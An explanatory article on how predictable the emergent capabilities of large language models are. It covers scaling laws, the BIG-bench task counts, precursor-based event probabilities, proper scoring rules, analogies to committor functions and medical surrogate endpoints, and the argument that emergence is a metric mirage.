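# How predictable emergent AI capabilities are from scaling and precursor signals

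## What is being predicted when a capability is called emergent

Emergent capabilities are abilities that small AI models lack and larger models of the same kind have. Researchers have applied the term to skills as different as adding three-digit numbers, answering exam questions and following written instructions. Forecasting one means estimating, before or during a model's training, whether the model will have that ability. The average performance of language models improves with size so regularly that developers can calculate much of it in advance. Scores on individual tasks often depart from this pattern, which makes them hard to forecast.

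### A smooth loss and a sudden score

A large language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes a large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average error in these predictions, usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the correct token.

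Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, data or model size. It is usually a power law, *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss and *C* the compute. On logarithmic axes this becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a power law of this kind. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) recounts that, for the later GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a trend to small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources, and that the extrapolation accurately predicted a key overall measure of performance.

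Most users care about whether a model can do particular tasks, not about its loss. Developers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A model that only guesses scores at chance, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero on arithmetic problems where it must write its own answer. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what the model can do. They may put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), ask for intermediate steps before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting), allow several attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks.

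Here is how the two kinds of measurement can look side by side:

| GPT-3 model (parameters) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss (illustrative) | Three-digit addition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.88 | under 1% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.56 | under 1% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 2.47 | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.29 | 8% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.01 | 80% |

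The accuracies come from Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, and the compute figures from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The losses are made-up values from the formula *L* = 3.0 × (*C*/10²⁰)^(−0.05), which falls by about 11% for every tenfold rise in compute. A forecaster with only the first three rows could fit that formula and predict the last loss correctly. But the addition scores in those rows are all near zero, so extending their trend would predict a score near zero in the last row too.

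Both columns can be true at once because any one task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season.

### The definition, and a sorting of 210 tasks

Most later work takes its definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They write that performance typically stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this account but notes the objection that the choice of scoring rule produces the jumps.

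The critical scale varies by more than four orders of magnitude across the examples that Wei and colleagues list. Writing out intermediate steps started to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Performance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, stayed at chance until 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also sorts 210 tasks by hand from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 language tasks. Performance improved smoothly with scale on 58 tasks, emerged on 67, and was no better than random for any model on 45. On the other 40, it was too noisy to judge, unrelated to scale, or worse in larger models. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, and 42 only with PaLM, a later Google model family. The paper found no clear trend in which types of task were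 especially prone to emergence. Arithmetic and mathematics, the standard examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

One task in three is a rough base rate for whether a new task will behave this way, but it is shaky because two co-authors used their own judgement to decide what counted as "near-random". The BIG-bench team had its own indicator of sudden improvement, "breakthroughness". According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), the task of identifying chemical elements scored high on it, yet Wei and colleagues list the same task as improving smoothly. The two teams may have looked at different models or scoring rules, in which case whether a task counts as "abrupt" depends on those choices.

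### Four claims in one word

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the formal definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument clearly relies on both. In ordinary use, the word "emergent" combines four claims, some of which can easily be true without the others: the ability was absent and is now present; it arrived abruptly; nobody predicted it; and nobody could have predicted it.

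CSET's explainer gives an example in which only the first claim holds. Professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five. Those abilities developed through many small improvements, and a coach who watched a player in his late teens might well have predicted them.

An ability can improve abruptly without being new or unpredictable. Suppose a developer has trained five families of models on one recipe, and in each family accuracy on some test rose from 40% to 90% between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. The weaker models already had the ability to some degree, and the developer can predict the jump in a sixth family before training it. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that an ability whose score jumps suddenly becomes predictable if somebody finds beforehand a related measure that rises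 smoothly, and that it may still count as emergent. They doubt that anyone has shown that suitable measures exist for every disputed ability.

A change in capability can be surprising even when the capability is not absent in smaller models and the change is not abrupt. A contest on "inverse scaling" collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Anwar and colleagues recount that on almost all of these tasks, performance rose again at the largest compute scale measured. Extrapolating from the earlier decline would have predicted the wrong direction. Yet small models had done better on the tasks than middle-sized ones, and a U-shaped curve can turn gradually.

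The fourth claim is much stronger, and the scaling curves do not support it. A precursor is anything measurable beforehand that carries information about the event. When an extrapolation from a score at chance fails, that score was a poor precursor, but another might have done better. CSET rules out "strong emergence" for deep learning, the philosophical notion that even complete knowledge of the parts would not yield the behaviour of the whole. The fourth claim can hold without the first two, but only in a contrived case. For example, every model, large or small, might score about 70% on a test, give or take a point that depends on a physical random-number generator at the start of training. No ability appears and nothing jumps, but no prior information fixes the last point. The fourth claim could then hold without the third only if someone made a lucky guess. Real training runs do vary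 by chance, so for some abilities the best possible forecast may be a probability.

Berti and colleagues follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell in using "emergent" more strictly. They require evidence that the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description of its workings explains the behaviour. An abrupt rise in benchmark scores is neither necessary nor sufficient by that standard. A forecaster who only wants to predict what the model will be able to do can leave open whether such a reorganisation has occurred.

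### What a forecasting question has to fix

A usable question names a capability event, meaning that a stated ability meets a stated criterion by a stated point. The choice of criterion can change the scale at which an ability counts as emergent. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. In the table above, the model of that size gets 8% of the additions right. That is better than chance, but only the 175-billion model, with about fourteen times the compute, is right more often than not. GPT-3 had no size in between, so the exact scale at which accuracy passes 50% is unknown.

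The criterion should also specify how the capability is elicited. On Word in Context, GPT-3 performed at chance with one example in the prompt. With several examples, it reached about 55% on the development questions, but this gain did not hold on the separate test set. Whether GPT-3 "can do this task" depends on which of these results is used.

The lead is the distance between the last observation and the event. From the 2.7-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion one, it is a factor of about 66 in compute, which is a long way to extrapolate a fitted curve. Anwar and colleagues want a forecast to state its purpose and the range over which it must hold. Two leading methods they reviewed had been shown to be accurate only up to twice the scale of the data used for the fit. The question must also specify what kind of error is acceptable and how large it can be. A team budgeting for hardware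 may accept a predicted score within ten points of the actual one, whereas a team responsible for safeguards may accept several false alarms to avoid one miss.

Predictions also differ in whether they place the event at a model scale, a step within one training run, or a calendar date. Results for one of these do not transfer to the others without further assumptions.

Each point on the scale axis is a separate trained model, and the threshold at which an ability appears depends on the model family as well as the ability. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the 175-billion GPT-3 and the 137-billion LaMDA stayed near random, although those two models had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. Nobody had tested the differences one by one,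 because the training runs would have cost too much. "Scale" is also ambiguous, since DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used a similar amount of compute.

Learning can also be abrupt within a single training run, where the network's size stays fixed while the amount of text it has processed grows. In one form, called grokking, a network that has memorised its examples suddenly starts to generalise. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises both during training and across model sizes. The curves look alike, but a jump at step 40,000 is evidence that a network of this size can learn the skill from that much text. It does not show how small a network could still learn the skill, or whether the next model family will.

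Loss seems to provide a common measure for the two axes only while the data stay comparable. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes experiments in which Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a critical value, and model size made little further difference. However, the survey also cites two models that had equal perplexity (a rescaling of loss) but dramatically different abilities after a shift in the distribution of the data.

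Predicting the date when a capability will appear also requires predicting what people will do in the meantime. CSET notes that the size of the models companies will train next year depends partly on economics. Thresholds also fall as methods improve. Researchers first found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but others soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A forecaster who had treated 68 billion as fixed would have predicted too late a date for everyone with a smaller budget. Some capabilities are discovered without any new training. According to Bowman, several months after GPT-3's broad release, researchers discovered that it could do chain-of-thought reasoning.

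### Why the answer is wanted early

Developers have to pay for training before they can see what a model can do. Scaling laws make the investment less risky, since a lower loss tends to bring better performance across many tasks, but they don't predict which abilities will appear. Bowman compares the investment to "buying a mystery box" because the laboratory can expect valuable new capabilities but cannot say with confidence what they will be, or what preparations a responsible release will need. Ganguli and colleagues raise the same worry about harmful abilities, which may be missing from every small model that a developer could cheaply study.

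Another reason for governments is that testing a finished model takes time. CSET mentions trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Developing and running them for GPT-4 took almost a year from its release, and the study still had limitations. Such tests can generally show that a capability is present, but a negative result may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt.

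## Two kinds of forecast: the event probability and the single metric

Before the finished model can be tested, forecasters use earlier measurements, such as the loss, scores on easier tasks and results from smaller models. They can combine all of these to estimate the probability of the capability event, or base the forecast on just one. Both forecasts can be correct on average over many training runs and still differ widely for a particular run.

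### Definitions

Let *S* be the precursor state, meaning the full set of precursor readings on a model or training run at one moment, and let *s* be one particular set of readings. *E* is the capability event. The horizon *h* is the amount of compute, training or time within which the event has to happen. For three-digit addition, *E* might be "at least half of these 1,000 sums correct with this prompt", and *h* might be a tenfold rise in training compute. The event probability is

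*q*(*s*) = P(*E* within *h* | *S* = *s*),

where the bar means "given that". A forecaster who changes the criterion, the horizon or the list of readings is estimating a different *q*.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a similar definition but conditions on the complete history of the AI systems, their users and their results, which nobody records in full. In *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026), the forecaster first declares which information counts, and the limits on prediction depend on that choice. The "full" state therefore includes only what was recorded. If two runs differ in some relevant way that nobody measured, *q*(*s*) averages over the difference.

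Before anyone looks at the readings, the probability of the event is the weighted sum

P(*E*) = Σ P(*s*) *q*(*s*)

over all states. This is the base rate, the share of all comparable runs in which the event happens. Once a forecaster has the readings for a run, the right forecast for that run is *q*(*s*), which may be far from P(*E*).

A single metric is a function *m*(*S*) that reduces the state to one reading. It may pick out one precursor or combine several by a fixed formula. The probability of the event given a reading *r* is

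P(*E* | *m* = *r*) = Σ P(*s* | *m* = *r*) *q*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the states that share the reading *r*. In other words, it is the average of *q* over those states. The forecaster loses nothing by using the metric if *q* is the same in all of them, so that *q* depends on *s* only through *m*. If *q* varies among them, the metric hides the variation.

### Two precursors and four states

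In this invented example, each of two precursors, A and B, is either present or absent halfway through training. A might be the ability to solve each step of a long task separately, and B the ability to keep track of many steps at once. Having only one of them does little to raise a model's chance of learning the long task by the end of the run, but a model with both has a good chance.

| Precursors present | Runs out of 1,000 | Event probability *q* | Expected events |
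|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 0.01 | 5 |
| A only | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| B only | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Both | 200 | 0.60 | 120 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 0.145 | 145 |

Suppose the developer measures only A. A is present in 400 runs, and 130 of them later have the event, so P(*E* | A) = 0.325. Of the 600 runs without A, 15 have the event, which gives 0.025. The event is thirteen times as likely with A as without it, so A is a good precursor by most standards. But half of the runs with A have a 5% chance of the event and the other half have a 60% chance, so 32.5% is not the chance for any individual run.

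Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example of the same effect in benchmark scores. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If users bring the first task three times as often as the second, the agent's average success rate is 35%, which is not its rate on either task.

If the developer sounds an alarm whenever A is present, the alarm misses 15 of the 145 events (10%) and sounds in 270 of the 855 runs that never have the event (32%). The 32% is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 270 of 400, or 68%.

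An alarm on B would miss the same number of events but sound in only 20% of the non-events. B is the better choice if the developer can watch only one precursor, but the developer can learn this only from the outcomes of earlier runs or a good theory of the task. Requiring both precursors for an alarm cuts the false-alarm rate to 9% but raises the share of missed events to 17%.

A change in how the developer trains models can also change the event probability that a precursor implies. Suppose that under a new recipe 400 runs in 1,000 still have A, but only 50 of those also have B. If the four values of *q* stay the same, P(*E* | A) falls from 0.325 to 0.119. A forecaster who watches only A would still quote 32.5%, while one who observes both A and B could keep using the same values of *q*. But those values may also change if the recipe affects a third precursor that nobody records.

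The example depends on A and B mattering mostly in combination. If the event probability had been 0.60 in every run with A and 0.01 in every run without it, measuring B would have wasted money. It is an empirical question which of these cases a real capability resembles, but in at least one training experiment a single precursor failed and a combination worked.

### Scoring the forecasts

Comparing forecasts requires a rule that turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. One simple rule, the absolute difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), can give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p* = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, and minimizes it by reporting zero.

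The Brier score instead squares the difference, (*p* − *y*)². The same forecaster now minimizes her expected penalty by reporting exactly 0.3. A scoring rule is proper if reporting her real belief gives a forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Pretraining loss has the same form, with the next token as the outcome.

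If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *q̂*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*q̂* − *q*)²,

as Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021) derive in *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*. The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21. The second term is the forecaster's own error. A convenient feature of the score is that one can calculate it from forecasts and outcomes without knowing *q*.

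Applied to the four-state example, with every forecaster using the correct probabilities for the information she has, the expected scores are:

| Information used | Stated probabilities | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.60 | 0.071 |
| B alone | 0.021 or 0.433 | 0.088 |
| A alone | 0.025 or 0.325 | 0.102 |
| Neither (base rate) | 0.145 | 0.124 |

Lower scores are better. Measuring A closes about two-fifths of the gap between the base rate's score and the full state's. The remaining 0.031 is the average squared difference between each run's *q* and the average *q* of all runs with the same reading. Nearly all of it comes from the 400 runs with A, because the metric gives the same reading to runs with a *q* of 5% and runs with a *q* of 60%.

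The order of the table follows partly from a theorem. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that adding information never worsens the expected score of a forecaster who uses the correct probabilities, under any proper scoring rule. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score stays the same only if the added information and the outcome are independent given what the forecaster already knew. This is the condition in the definitions that *q* depends on *s* only through *m*.

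A developer making a single yes-or-no decision may need less information. For example, a developer that adds safeguards whenever the event probability exceeds 8% would act on "B only" and "both" if it knew the full state. It would make the same decisions by watching B alone, despite the worse Brier score. Holzmann and Eulert give a similar case from finance, in which extra information changes the predicted distribution of losses but not the one quantile the user needs.

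Calibration is separate from informativeness. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. All four forecasts in the table are perfectly calibrated. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the base rate is always calibrated, although few people would call it informative. The base rate lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to runs that will have the event than to runs that won't.

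Bröcker shows that the expected penalty under any strictly proper score equals the uncertainty in the outcome, minus the resolution (how far the event's frequency under each forecast lies from the base rate), plus a penalty for miscalibration. The expected penalty is 0.124 − 0.022 + 0 = 0.102 for the forecast from A and 0.124 − 0.053 + 0 = 0.071 for the forecast from the full state.

Miscalibration can cancel the advantage of having more information. A forecaster who observes both precursors but overreacts, saying 100% when both are present and 0% otherwise, has an expected Brier score of 0.105, slightly worse than a calibrated forecast from A alone. Her expected logarithmic penalty is infinite, because the event sometimes happens when she has given it a 0% chance. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an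 evaluator has to choose a rule based on how the forecasts will be used.

These scores all measure the forecaster, not the AI model. GPT-3's 80% on three-digit addition is a score for the model, while a Brier score for someone's earlier guess about that result is a score for the forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the "base" system, which does the task, from the "alt" system, which predicts how well the base system will do. A model that fails every time is perfectly predictable, because a forecaster who always says 0% gets a perfect score. The paper also describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but differ in how predictable they are. For some cars, how winding or how foggy the road is is enough to predict success. Others need both, and for the rest neither helps much.

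### The committor function

Physicists and chemists who study rare events already use a quantity very close to *q*. They want to know, for example, whether a protein in some half-folded shape will fold completely or fall apart again. The committor function gives the probability that a system starting in state *x* reaches a target region before it reaches a given starting region. In the notation of Lucente and colleagues,

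*q*(*x*) = P[*T*_target(*x*) < *T*_start(*x*)],

where *T* is the time at which the system first enters a region. The committor is 0 in the starting region and 1 in the target region. According to *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), the idea goes back to Lars Onsager's "splitting probability" of 1938. *Computing Committor Functions for the Study of Rare Events Using Deep Learning* (2019) locates the transition states, where the system could easily go either way, around a value of 1/2.

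Committors are useful for simulating events so rare that a direct simulation would almost never produce one. "Splitting" algorithms simulate such events by repeatedly discarding the trajectories that have made the least progress towards the event and restarting from those that have made more. They measure progress with a score that researchers often choose by hand, such as the distance from the target. Lucente and colleagues explain that, for a widely used algorithm of this type, the committor is the score that minimises the variance of the estimated probability. A hand-picked score works well when researchers understand the system, but the algorithm may fail completely if the score is poor.

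But the committor is itself the probability that the simulation was supposed to find. A capability forecaster has the same problem, since she would hardly need the ideal metric if she already knew *q* well enough to choose it.

One of the test systems in the 2021 paper shows how a single coordinate can mislead. A particle moves at random on a two-dimensional surface with two deep wells, left and right, and a shallower well between and above them. Along the lower route between the deep wells, the committor switches abruptly from near 0 to near 1 as the particle moves from left to right. In the shallow well, it stays around 0.5 over a wide area. Horizontal position alone is therefore a sharp indicator on the lower route but nearly useless on the upper route through the shallow well.

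To compute the true committor for this toy system, the researchers simulated 10,000 trajectories from each point on a 250 by 250 grid, about 625 million in all. They then tried to estimate the committor from one long observed trajectory. When the data contained only one transition between the deep wells, the estimate missed the structure of the function. It started to look acceptable with two transitions, which happened to take different routes. This is an encouraging sign that a forecaster may need only a few events, but the system has only two variables, and the other system they studied has six.

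The comparison with training runs is looser than the shared formula suggests. A committor applies to a system whose present state contains everything relevant to its future. A network's complete weights, together with the training procedure and the remaining data, might come close to that, but a handful of benchmark scores does not. A capability forecast also usually has a fixed horizon, whereas a basic committor only gives the probability of reaching one region before another. The physicists' method would cost far too much at frontier scale, but with a small model a developer can copy it directly by saving the network partway through training, restarting it many times with different random orderings of the data, and counting how often the ability appears.

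### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have decades of experience replacing an outcome they care about with an earlier one. A trial that waits for deaths may need thousands of patients and many years. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage or lower blood pressure, appears sooner and in more patients. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gives smaller and shorter trials as a main motive for using surrogates, then asks what would justify the substitution.

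His answer is strict. A surrogate is valid if a test for any effect of the treatments on the surrogate is also a valid test for any effect on the true endpoint. To make this checkable, he writes λ for the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time *t*, *Z* for the history of the surrogate up to then (his symbol is *S*), and *x* for the treatment. The main criterion is

λ(*t*; *Z*, *x*) = λ(*t*; *Z*).

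In words, once we know what has happened to the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received adds no information about the true endpoint. The surrogate must also carry some information about that endpoint. Prentice also has to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate but the effects on average risk exactly cancel out.

The main criterion has the same form as Holzmann and Eulert's condition for losing nothing, with the treatment in place of the unmeasured precursors. It fails if a treatment can affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a cancer drug may shrink tumours but not save lives because its side effects are lethal. The most notorious example is irregular heartbeats, which doctors used as a surrogate for cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that irregular heartbeats were associated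 with more deaths and that a drug reduced them, but that follow-up trials found significantly more deaths among patients who took it.

Before the drug, irregular heartbeats helped predict death. The forecast failed because the drug changed the heartbeats and also affected the risk of death by another route. Similarly, a precursor that predicts an AI capability across ordinary training runs may stop predicting it when the developer deliberately changes the precursor. For example, if engineers remove training examples that resemble a warning test, the test score may drop while the ability it was meant to predict develops as before.

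Prentice also insists that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure may be an adequate surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a short coding test might track ability on longer programming tasks across models of different sizes trained on one recipe, but fail to track it between two recipes that give different amounts of practice with long tasks. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a later medical paper, quotes the maxim "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and explains that candidate surrogates usually hold up across individual patients but less often across treatments.

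When a surrogate fails his criterion, Prentice usually suggests measuring more. If treatments differ in how often they partly shrink a tumour, he would add categories for partial responses. If they differ in where tumours recur, he would record the site of recurrence. Each addition moves the surrogate from a single yes-or-no reading towards something like the full precursor state.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) write that his criteria are not easy to verify and match his own definition only when the endpoints are binary. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the central requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The same is arguably true of requiring an AI metric to capture everything that matters for *q*. It makes more sense to estimate how much a metric misses, and under which changes to training.

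### The case for a single metric

The comparison so far has assumed that the forecaster knows the true probabilities, but she has to estimate them. Each additional precursor spreads the same cases over more states.

If 30 earlier runs fall into the four states in the expected proportions, 15 have neither precursor, six have A only, three have B only and six have both. The true event probability in "B only" is 10%, so there is a 73% chance that none of those three runs has the event, and the forecaster would then estimate 0%. If one run has it, her estimate would be 33%. The estimate for "both" is also rough, with a standard error of 20 percentage points around 60%.

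The forecast from the full state still scores better on average here than the forecast from A. Sampling error adds about 0.013 to the expected Brier score of the full-state forecast and 0.008 to that of the forecast from A, bringing them to roughly 0.084 and 0.11. Thirty comparable cases are just about enough to estimate a probability for each of four states, even if some of the individual estimates are poor.

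The earlier runs cannot support many more precursors. Ten yes-or-no precursors make 1,024 possible states, most of which would contain no earlier run. If the eight extra precursors are irrelevant and each new run matches exactly one earlier run, a forecaster who copies that run's outcome has an expected Brier score of 0.143, which is worse than ignoring every precursor and quoting the base rate. More information can therefore hurt a forecaster who has to learn the probabilities from a small sample, even though it helps one who already knows them.

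Forecasters can pool similar cases rather than require exact matches. Lucente and colleagues do this with "analogues", the observed states closest to the one in question. Averaging over more analogues reduces noise but includes states that are less alike. Forecasters can also pool cases by fitting a formula, such as one in which each precursor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the event. Every such method relies on an assumption about which runs resemble each other, which is hard to check with few outcomes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes this dependence explicit by defining unpredictability as the best expected score that some fixed family of predictors can reach within a given budget.

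A single metric avoids much of this. A laboratory can measure it often and cheaply. Outsiders can repeat the measurement and check whether it crossed a threshold, which is much harder with a probability that an expert estimated from twenty different signals. The laboratory can also fix the metric and the threshold before training starts, whereas if there are many precursors and no rule for combining them, somebody who wants to keep training can usually find a reassuring reading.

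A fixed rule has these advantages even when it uses several readings. In the invented example, the developer could commit beforehand to counting how many of the two precursors are present. This merges "A only" with "B only", which have similar event probabilities of 5% and 10%. The expected Brier score is only about 0.0002 higher than with the full state, and the 30 earlier runs fall into groups of 15, nine and six. An outsider could check the count as easily as a reading of A. The count works well here because the invented probabilities suit it. In a real case, the developer would need theory or past outcomes to know that a simple count is reasonable.

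Testing one model on a thousand prompts measures that model precisely but yields only one example of a precursor state followed by an outcome. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that repeating the same tasks with an agent reduces uncertainty about its score on those tasks, but not about its performance on tasks outside the sample, and cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

### What the probability means for a single run

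A company carries out each frontier training run only once. If a forecaster says a run has a 60% chance of producing some ability, what would make that number right?

A 60% chance that a capability will emerge can mean that 60% of reruns from the same state would produce it. This probability is called the committor, and small experiments can test it. The forecast can also mean that 60% of earlier runs with the same readings produced the capability. For a frontier run, however, those earlier runs used less compute and often different data and methods, so forecasters have to judge which ones are comparable. Two careful forecasters may choose different sets of runs and get different frequencies.

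The number can also be a degree of belief. Bröcker recounts that early researchers on scoring rules mainly wanted to elicit probabilities from human experts, and that Leonard Savage, following Bruno de Finetti, used proper scores to define subjective probability without using frequencies. Weather forecasters later built up archives long enough to check whether it rained on 30% of the days they had given a 30% chance of rain. Frontier AI has no such archive, because runs are few and the methods keep changing. So for a single frontier run, *q* is best understood as a degree of belief, based partly on frequencies from smaller runs.

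Some probabilities are still better forecasts than others, but the outcome of one run can barely test a forecast of 60%. The Brier penalty is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and neither result is surprising. But a forecaster can give probabilities for many capabilities across many models, and her calibration across all of them is evidence of how far to trust her next forecast. Questions about the same run should not count as independent, since one unexpected success in training may settle dozens of them together.

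The 60% could reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Chance in the rest of training may decide the outcome, so that reruns would split 60 to 40. In that case, no further measurement at this stage can settle the question. Or nearly every rerun may end the same way, and the forecaster does not know which way. One more precursor could then move the forecast close to 0 or 1, and may be worth a good deal of money. Researchers can repeat runs of a small model to find out which situation holds for that model, though the frontier run may behave differently.

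## Whether the choice of metric creates the jump

Two metrics can score the same answers very differently. In a test of long addition, one metric might give credit for each correct digit, while another gives a point only if the whole sum is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. They dispute two claims implied by the word "emergent", that abilities arrive abruptly and that nobody could have predicted them.

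### From single tokens to whole answers

The argument starts from the smooth fall in loss as models grow, which suggests that the probability *p* of getting a given token right rises smoothly too. But many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has *L* tokens (here *L* is a length, not a loss) and errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

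accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives:

| Chance of getting one token right, *p* | Loss per token, −ln *p* | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Making three fewer errors per answer raises the model's score by 11 percentage points between the first and second rows, but making only half an error fewer raises it by 25 points between the third and last.

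The formula alone gives a steep curve, and sparse data can make it look like a sudden jump. A model with *p* = 0.5 has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 questions, so the test cannot distinguish it from a much worse model. More questions or repeated sampling would reveal its small success rate. Gaps between models can have a similar effect. If the family has no model between *p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.95, accuracy appears to jump from 11% to 60%.

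Multiple-choice tests distort the score differently. The model gets a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct one's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes such a benchmark score as P(*Z* > *τ*), where *Z* is a continuous score and *τ* is a threshold. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that the thresholded score can jump even if the underlying score rises only in tiny steps. But an average over thousands of questions jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same scale.

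### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to reach the correct answer. For an answer of *L* tokens, each correct with probability *p*, this distance is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), so it changes in proportion to the error rate per token. Measured this way, performance improved smoothly with model size.

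They also generated more test problems. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* implies. This supports the formula for these two tasks, although they acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that the error rate varies within an answer.

On BIG-bench, the researchers had to rely mostly on published scores. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by a numerical indicator. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the cases, though this may partly reflect how often BIG-bench uses those metrics. The researchers could test the LaMDA models more directly because those models' outputs were available. The jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared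 when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which they applied to the probabilities the model gives to the answer options.

The paper also warns about multiple comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. Multiplying these gives about 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the total at about a million. A few would probably show an abrupt jump by chance.

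In the last set of experiments, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the reconstruction errors shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters, but seemed to gain the ability abruptly when they were scored on classifying several in a row without a mistake. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

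In a Stanford HAI article, Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, saying that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in it implies that language models cannot have such abilities.

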